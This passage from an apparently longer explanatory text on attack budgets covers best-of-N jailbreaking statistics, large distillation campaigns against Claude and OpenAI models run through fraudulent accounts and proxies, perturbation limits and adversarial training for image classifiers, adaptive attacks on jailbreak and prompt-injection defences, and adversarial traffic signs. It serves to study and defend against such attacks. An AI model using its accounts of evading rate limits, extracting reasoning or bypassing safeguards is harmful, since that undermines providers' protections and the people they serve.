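| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A model that refuses 99.9% of the time offers little protection against someone who can ask 10,000 times, if the attempts are independent.

In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues tested repeated tries by sending models many random variations of harmful requests, for example with scrambled letters or odd capitals. With 10,000 variations per request, they got a harmful answer from GPT-4o for 89% of the requests. The share of requests that succeeded within $N$ tries, $S(N)$, roughly followed a power law:

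$$-\ln S(N) = aN^{-b}.$$

The success rate under the power law rises much more slowly than under the formula for independent tries. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the requests within 100 tries and $b$ is 0.5. The power law then predicts success on 93% within 10,000 tries. If tries were independent and had the same success rate for every request, the share still failing after 10,000 tries would be $0.5^{100}$, effectively zero.

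One likely reason is that some requests are much harder than others, just as the rare trigger in the agent experiments seemed to work mainly on a few prompts. If half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average is about 5%. That would give 99.4% success within 100 tries if it applied to every request. The actual figure would be 55%, because nearly all the easy requests would succeed and most of the hard ones wouldn't. So the attack success rate for one try isn't enough to predict the rate for a thousand, and researchers have to measure both.

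Attackers can also learn from their failures, which the formula for independent tries leaves out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The company then ran a larger campaign with the few techniques that had worked, so each query was presumably far more likely to succeed.

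### Collecting answers to train another model

Distillation is a normal way for a developer to make a cheaper version of its own model. In February 2026, three US companies complained that others were distilling their models without permission. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in a memo to a congressional committee, and that Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning.

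The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company claimed that three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it.

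Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Oliynyk and colleagues group academic attacks by their maximum number of queries, and an attack that uses one million falls in the top group. The campaigns may have collected more than they needed, since Anthropic says it got significant improvements from fewer exchanges in its own experiments.

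### Limits on accounts and limits on attackers

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time. If the limit is $r$ requests per account per day, an attacker with $n$ accounts can send

$$Q = n \times r \times T$$

requests in $T$ days. The provider sets $r$, but the attacker has a lot of control over $n$. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that rate, one account would need about 480 years to make 151 million exchanges, but 3,500 accounts would need only 50 days.

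Other campaigns used each account much less. The averages below come from the companies' own counts. The OpenAI figures are from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Campaign, as attributed by the company | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba on Claude, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
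| Zhipu on Claude, cleaning extracted reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi on Claude | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot on Claude, one relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| Campaign on OpenAI, partly attributed to Moonshot | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 | about 2 |

A limit of 50 requests a day per account would have reduced Alibaba's peak by about 94%, if Alibaba had opened no more accounts. It would hardly have affected the last three campaigns unless a few accounts sent most of the requests. It would also be too low for many honest developers, whose coding agents can easily make that many requests in an afternoon.

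The cost of accounts matters more. Suppose each account costs $5 to set up and makes 860 requests a day. Setup adds about 0.6 cents to the cost of each request if the provider bans the account after a day, and about 7 cents if it bans the account after two hours. Stricter identity checks raise the setup cost, and faster detection reduces the number of requests each account can make.

Banning accounts may not stop a campaign for long. Anthropic reports that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. One proxy network in the February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. An attacker may therefore use thousands of accounts, and several attackers may share the same account. Open-source tools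 that reroute API requests are easy to get. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a committee report on these tools and says people had copied and modified two of the public code repositories about 11,000 times.

Some of the traffic looked like ordinary use because it came from real users. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of them for training. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. An attacker who only buys records sends no queries, so query limits don't affect them.

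### How strong the attributions are

All these attributions are company claims. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in the February ones, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the Moonshot ones to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. These findings are fairly specific, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the cases to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

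According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity in the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that one actor was behind all of it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the attribution.

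The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. However, some of its dates conflict with model release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025, before that period ended.

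Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. The Chinese government called the US allegations "unfounded accusations" and said distillation is common in the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The government also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Neither reply addresses the account records that Anthropic describes.

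### When a flagged query costs more

In 2023, Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that counting all queries equally is a misleading way to measure how hard an attack is to carry out. A service that filters malware or harmful pictures may suspend an account that submits them, so a flagged query hurts the attacker more than an accepted one. They found that existing label-only attacks made large numbers of flagged queries. Their redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but often needed many more queries in total.

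Suppose, for example, that an attacker can alter a malicious file to any of 1,000 degrees and wants the smallest alteration that gets it past a filter. Testing the midpoint and halving the range each time takes about ten queries, of which the filter flags about five. Starting with the most altered version, which the filter accepts, and reducing the alteration one degree at a time until the filter flags it takes about 500 queries on average, but only one is flagged. If each accepted query costs one cent and each flagged query loses the attacker a $5 account, halving costs about $25 and going step by step costs about $10, despite using fifty times as many queries.

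CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that since 24 September 2026 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where its filters wrongly block less than 0.1% of legitimate ones. Before that, blocked requests apparently cost the attacker less than successful ones. Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for customers who keep trying, and has sometimes banned accounts in under two hours. The company that tested 12,000 extraction techniques would now have to pay for many of its failures, and might lose its accounts before finding a technique that works.

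### Comparing queries with one another

A single distillation request may look harmless. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an honest customer could also ask. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Shared payment methods and matching timing also helped it link accounts.

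Academic work on detection across queries began with simpler attacks. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing a customer's recent images and raising an alarm when new ones are too similar, since an attacker estimating a gradient has to send many close variations. This caught standard attacks well, but in 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that attackers could evade several such defences by adjusting how similar their queries were. Distillation prompts can also cover different tasks, so providers need signals besides similarity, such as a new account immediately using its full allowance.

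OpenAI's July case gives some idea of how long detection can take. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Tom's Hardware reports that volume stayed low at first and jumped on 24 and 25 July, and that the activity ended by 28 July. According to The Tribune, the 16,000 requests on those two days came from more than 4,000 users, and OpenAI found a cluster of more than 15,000 by looking for related prompts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI's enforcement against distillation now covers thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

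A provider sees only its own traffic, and attackers can switch to another service automatically when one blocks them. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare activity across their services. OpenAI and Anthropic say they share warning signs with other providers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its newer defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. That figure can include only the extraction that Anthropic detects. According to CNN Chile, the company also told the press that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, so the drop may shrink as attackers adapt.

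OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test with automated attackers that adapted. The average success rate for recovering reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to each of the 16,000 requests in July, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. This would ruin a distillation campaign, which needs many successes. It would hinder someone who needs only one much less, because about 350 independent tries at 0.2% give an even chance of at least one success.

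### What a budget should state

A budget for an attack on a hosted model should state the number of queries, the tokens sent and received, the number of accounts, the time taken and the number of flagged queries. Tokens matter because an exchange may be one sentence or a long programming session. Anthropic measured the campaigns in exchanges but, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, used reasoning tokens to measure the later reduction. Readers therefore can't work out how many exchanges the new defences stopped.

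Academic papers often leave out even more. Oliynyk and colleagues had to work out most of the threat models in their survey from the experiments, because few papers stated one. A more useful paper might report that its attack took 50,000 queries and 20 million tokens, through ten accounts over a week, and that the provider's filters flagged 100 of the queries. An API provider could compare these numbers with its own limits and estimate how many of the ten accounts it would have banned before the attack finished.

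## The 8/255 pixel limit in image benchmarks

A perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an input. The best-known budget, from research on image classifiers, lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which papers write as ε = 8/255.

### Three ways to measure a change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. If $\delta_i$ is the change to number $i$, the $L_p$ norm of the whole change is

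$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and $L_\infty$ is simply the size of that largest change. $L_0$ counts how many numbers changed at all. (It isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same.)

Take a grey image of four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
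|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Altered | 108 | 100 | 196 | 51 |
| Change | 8 | 0 | −4 | 1 |

Three pixels changed, so $L_0 = 3$. The other two norms are $L_2 = \sqrt{64 + 0 + 16 + 1} = 9$ and $L_\infty = 8$. Papers often divide pixel values by 255 first, which makes $L_2$ about 0.035 and $L_\infty$ about 0.031.

The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker can make. Under an $L_0$ limit of 1, the attacker can turn one black pixel white. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of 8, the attacker can't do that but can change every pixel by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

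CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each has 3,072 numbers. Under ε = 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values (up to eight steps of 1/255 in either direction, or unchanged), which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ versions of one image. If every number moves by the full eight steps, the $L_2$ distance is 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 commonly used in $L_2$ benchmarks for these images. However, an attacker could change a single number by 127 steps within that $L_2$ limit, which the $L_\infty$ limit rules out.

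### Where the limit came from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified the $L_\infty$ norm by the precision of digital images. An image that stores each pixel value in 8 bits discards any detail smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change because of differences that small.

They also explained how such small changes could matter. Suppose a linear model multiplies each number by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. An attacker who raises the numbers with positive weights by ε, and lowers those with negative weights by ε, changes the total by

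$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

In a linear model, shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by ε = 8/255 in the direction that raises the weighted total changes that total as much as moving 96 numbers of average weight across their full range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same approach to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the network's error.

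The precision argument supports a limit of about one step in pixel value, which "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used for an example from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper used much larger limits elsewhere. It allowed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

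Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made 8 the standard limit for CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture which images people see as similar, and used the $L_\infty$ limit as a natural first version while calling for better ones. The choice of eight steps is a judgement about what people won't notice or mind, and precision alone can't justify it.

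### Training against the worst change

With a fixed set of allowed changes $\Delta$, Mądry and colleagues could state the goal of training as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the problem any evasion attacker faces, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst error low on average. Training this way is called adversarial training.

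In practice, for each batch, the training program attacks every picture, then updates the parameters on the attacked pictures with their original labels. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the limit and took seven steps. Each step moved every number by 2 in the direction that increased the error, then pulled any number more than 8 from its original value back to the limit. That pull-back is trivial to compute for an $L_\infty$ limit, which probably helped make the limit popular.

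Training against an attack with several steps mattered. A network trained at the 8/255 limit against the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues learned to handle the narrow set of changes that method produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Their PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on some pictures and kept finding errors of about the same size, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for this network, since a later, stronger set of attacks lowered its accuracy only to 44.0%.

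### The leaderboard since 2020

That later figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The score, called robust accuracy, is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after all four. Any score based on particular attacks is only an upper bound on true robustness, because other attacks might succeed where these fail.

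On the leaderboard of late 2020, four published defences had a robust accuracy below 2% under the standard test, AutoAttack. Developers could learn to beat AutoAttack because it is fixed, so *RobustBench* invites outsiders to submit results from attacks adapted to particular defences.

| CIFAR-10 network, $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
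| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| *MeanSparse*, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The fourth row is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies a network after training, and its best result uses the same architecture as the Bartoldson network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the Bartoldson network first. None of the 98 models that Bunzel counted in this category is newer than 2024. Either slower progress or less interest in submitting models could explain this.

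### Why the scores stopped rising

One obstacle is computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked every training picture with ten steps of PGD, which makes each update about nine times as expensive as in ordinary training. Their best network also learned from 300 million artificial pictures, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real ones for training. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the error with

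$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants (two of which also depend on the quality of the artificial pictures). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a large factor, though it would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands before scaling up became practical.

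Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether a ceiling near 90% was plausible. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions of the 2,629 test pictures that AutoAttack had made their network misclassify. The people got about 64% of them right. Assuming they would have got all the other test pictures right, their overall score would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. Excluding those raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

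The human figure comes from a small sample of three colleagues, who also misclassified more than a tenth of the same pictures before any alteration, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. Still, most of them gave the same wrong answer as the network on 39% of the invalid pictures. A limit of 8/255 is evidently large enough to turn some objects into others in pictures this small.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation for the difficulty. The researchers collected images that a network confidently classifies as "cat", most of which look like noise to a person, and estimated in how many independent directions such images vary. The estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of object. A set that extends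 in nearly every direction is close to any picture, just as a large sheet is usually closer than a thread to a random point in a room. A picture of a dog therefore always has an image nearby that the network classifies as "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, though even the best were far from 20. This is a correlation, and robust training might reduce the dimensions without that reduction being what protects the network.

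Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of them correctly, so the *MeanSparse* network makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Robust models on this benchmark score an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on unaltered pictures than undefended networks of the same or similar design.

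Whether that price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs are attacks within the limit, and the undefended model fails on all of them. The robust model gets more inputs right overall if

$$0.936(1-q) + 0.753q > 0.995(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 7%. Few services face anything like that, though one successful attack may cost far more than one ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold.

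### Small numbers and similar pictures

The limit is meant to approximate whether a changed image still looks the same to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) that images within such a limit can look different from the original, and that images beyond it can look the same.

Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph changes nearly every pixel value, and the result can be far from the original in $L_\infty$ distance even though the two look alike. In two pairs of images that Sharif and colleagues measured, the distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, yet each pair plainly shows the same animal. Adversarial training within an $L_\infty$ limit doesn't cover such changes, and *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models trained this way remain vulnerable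 to small rotations and shifts.

Pictures can also be close together and look different. Sharif and colleagues showed 399 people either original images, altered ones meant to fool only the network, or equally distant ones meant to fool people too:

| Norm and distance | Originals | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, about 4–5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
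| $L_2$ of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers. The digits are the most striking case, because a researcher with a photo editor could turn one digit into another by changing a few dozen pixels. The $L_\infty$ result is weaker evidence about the benchmark, because 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found are better evidence, because they were all within that limit.

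A network can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes that altered what people saw in an image while the network kept its original answer. This worked even on networks mathematically proven to keep the same answer under any change of that size. The proofs were correct, but they did not guarantee that the answer still matched the image. The researchers found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this kind of error more common.

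The benchmark scores these cases backwards. If an altered image of a horse now looks like a dog to people, the benchmark counts "dog" as wrong and "horse" as correct.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

Another objection is that few attackers have reason to stay within such a limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security purposes to give at least one convincing example of a real situation that fits them. Such examples are hard to find for tiny pixel changes. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, add a border, or take a new photograph. The picture has to remain useful to its intended viewers, but it needn't resemble an original. Attacks with no fixed distance from an original are often called unrestricted. The limit fits better when an attacker must alter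 a specific image without its owner noticing.

For malware, a small distance is almost meaningless. A detector typically converts a program into a list of features, such as which system functions it calls. An attacker can compute which features to change, but then needs a real program that has those features and still does its job. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this a problem-space attack, because the attacker modifies the real object rather than its list of features. Inserting code to add one feature usually adds others, which the paper calls side-effect features. The tweets aimed at the exploit predictor had the same complication.

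The program still has to work after it is changed, so $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes, may include adding a megabyte of unused code but exclude changing a single byte. This means no norm describes $\Delta$ well.

### What a norm is still good for

The best argument for the norm is that it sets a precise test that a defence can clearly fail. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within 8/255, so nobody can dismiss a successful attack within that limit as unfair. The four defences that fell below 2% would have been harder to refute if their developers had promised only to resist changes that "look natural".

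A network that fails against changes within the 8/255 limit will also fail against attackers who can set pixels freely, because they can make the same changes. A network that withstands those changes may still fail against larger ones. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for attackers with direct access to pixels, as long as it excludes pictures whose content has changed. Failing it is weaker evidence that a network is vulnerable to people who put stickers on road signs, since they can't set pixels directly.

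Norm limits also make it possible to prove that no allowed change will alter a classification. For a linear classifier that answers "cat" when its score is above zero, no change within the limit can lower the score by more than $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.35, so an input that scores 0.5 will still be classified as "cat" after any allowed change. Researchers can compute similar but looser bounds for deep networks, layer by layer. Adversarial training alone provides no such proof, because PGD may miss the worst change.

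Some researchers have tried to measure the distance between images in a way that reflects human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm with LPIPS, which compares how a neural network represents two images internally and weights the differences to match people's judgements. But this measure is itself a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people can't see can often reverse such a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third.

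### Text and images for language models

Text has no equivalent of moving a pixel by one step. Researchers can limit the number of words or letters an attacker changes, but adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning of a sentence. And an attacker who writes the whole prompt has no original to stay close to. The problem becomes

$$\max_{s \in S} J(f(s)),$$

where $S$ contains every text the model will accept and $J$ scores how far the model's response $f(s)$ serves the attacker's goal.

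All the allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 picture are supposed to have the same correct label, so a program can mark the answers. Texts in $S$ call for different responses, and a person or another model has to judge whether each response is harmful. This difference doesn't come from the number of possibilities, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about as many texts of 756 tokens as there are allowed versions of one picture. Instead of a pixel limit, the attacker faces limits on the number of queries, the computing power, and which part of the model's context they can write.

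Without an agreed limit, it is also harder to tell whether a defence has had a serious test. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

For images given to a language model, a pixel limit makes sense when somebody other than the attacker might see the image. A user who wants the model to break its rules has nobody to hide the image from and can upload anything, including a photograph of written instructions. In 2025, Lukas Aichberger and colleagues studied a case where the limit does make sense, agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They altered a patch of the screen, such as part of a desktop background or a picture posted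 on social media, so that an agent that captured it would carry out harmful actions. Such an attack should be limited in how visible the change is, and also in which part of the screen it covers, because the user's own windows fill the rest.

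## Altered traffic signs and physical access

The pixel limits in image benchmarks assume an attacker who edits a model's input directly. An attacker with only physical access must change an object before a camera captures it.

### What the camera takes away

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe most of what this attacker loses:

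- Exact values. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register very small changes.
- A fixed angle and distance. Both change continuously as a car approaches.
- Lighting and weather. There may also be dirt on the sign or the lens.
- The background. The attacker can alter the sign but not the trees behind it.
- The choice of frame. A car takes many pictures of one sign, and its software may combine the results.

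In 2016, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone from almost straight ahead, and found that a classifier still misclassified some of them. They measured the effect of printing and photographing with a "destruction rate", which *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines as the share of altered images that the model no longer misclassifies after a transformation. Other researchers soon found that ordinary changes of viewpoint often made these attacks fail.

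### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by designing one alteration for many simulated views at once. They call the method expectation over transformation. Let $x$ be the original, $x'$ the altered version, $y^*$ the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $t$ a change of view drawn at random from a chosen range $T$. The attacker solves

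$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big].$$

The first term rewards alterations that produce the wrong answer on average over the views. The second penalises visible differences, measured by $d$ and weighted by $\lambda$. The attacker's program estimates the average by sampling new views at every step.

Suppose five viewing angles are equally likely. Pattern A gives the wrong answer a probability of 99% from straight ahead and 1% from the other four angles, while pattern B gives it 60% from all five. An attacker who controls the exact image would choose A. Expectation over transformation favours B because its average log-probability is about −0.5, compared with about −3.7 for A.

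For solid objects, $x$ is the colour pattern on the surface and $t$ renders the object from a random position. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered patterns and took 100 photographs of each. An image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%.

An alteration generally has to be larger to work from more views, and it isn't guaranteed to work from views outside the chosen range. In the simulations used to design these objects, the longest camera distance was only 20% greater than the shortest. When a car approaches a sign from 250 feet away to 10 feet, the longest distance is 25 times the shortest. The attackers also had full access to the classifier, including its gradients.

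### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues used a similar average for road signs, but included real photographs as well as simulated views. They confined the alteration to the sign, or to patches shaped like graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer couldn't reproduce.

They attacked two classifiers they had built, one trained on US signs and the other mostly on German ones. The laboratory test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees. For the drive-by test, they mounted a phone on a car, drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful if the classifier mistook the stop sign for one particular speed limit sign.

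| Alteration | Classifier | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed to cause a misreading from five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. A system that acts on a single correct reading would therefore correct the error, but one that takes a vote across readings from the whole approach might never do so.

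The researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they later cropped the images partly at random, the black and white stickers made the US classifier output the intended speed limit only 70% of the time, and the German one 60%. A real car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the stickers would fool the detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted the attack to the YOLO detector.

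### Four cars on a rooftop

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, in real driving conditions. Because results from one system are weak evidence about others, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, but the four are among these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

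The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the later version of the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues. The attacker had no access to the cars' models and designed each alteration on one of two public models. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign and 30 combinations in all. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

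The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both targeted stop sign detection on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of the same attacks transferred between academic models.

The academic success rates didn't even rank the attacks correctly. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never worked on any of the cars, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, fooled one car in all three attempts.

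### A sign the car has already detected

Part of the explanation may be that many cars store a sign's position. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars tested still treated the sign as present until they had passed the spot.

This changes what an attack has to achieve. Divide the approach into $m$ segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let $f_j$ be the attack's success rate in segment $j$. An attack that hides a real sign has to work in every segment, whereas one that makes the car detect a fake sign has to work in only one:

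$$H = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, hiding works 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to printed stop signs and academic models, giving the attacker full access to the model. Averaged over frames, the three hiding attacks worked 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of the time. When memory was included, the rates fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. The paper that introduced the second attack also proposed a way to fake signs. Frame by frame, this worked about a third as often as the hiding attack, but with memory its rate rose to 87.6%, almost twice that of hiding. Wang and colleagues didn't test fake signs on the four cars, so this remains a prediction.

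A car's speed also affects how well a hiding attack works. A car covers the last 30 metres to a sign in about 2.2 seconds at 30 mph but 13.4 seconds at 5 mph, so the slower car has six times as long to detect the sign at least once. The rooftop tests may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

Memory can't explain all of the failed attacks. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Multiplying the rates also treats the segments as independent. If an attack works throughout some approaches and fails throughout others, memory lowers its success rate by much less than this calculation gives.

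### Words instead of patterns

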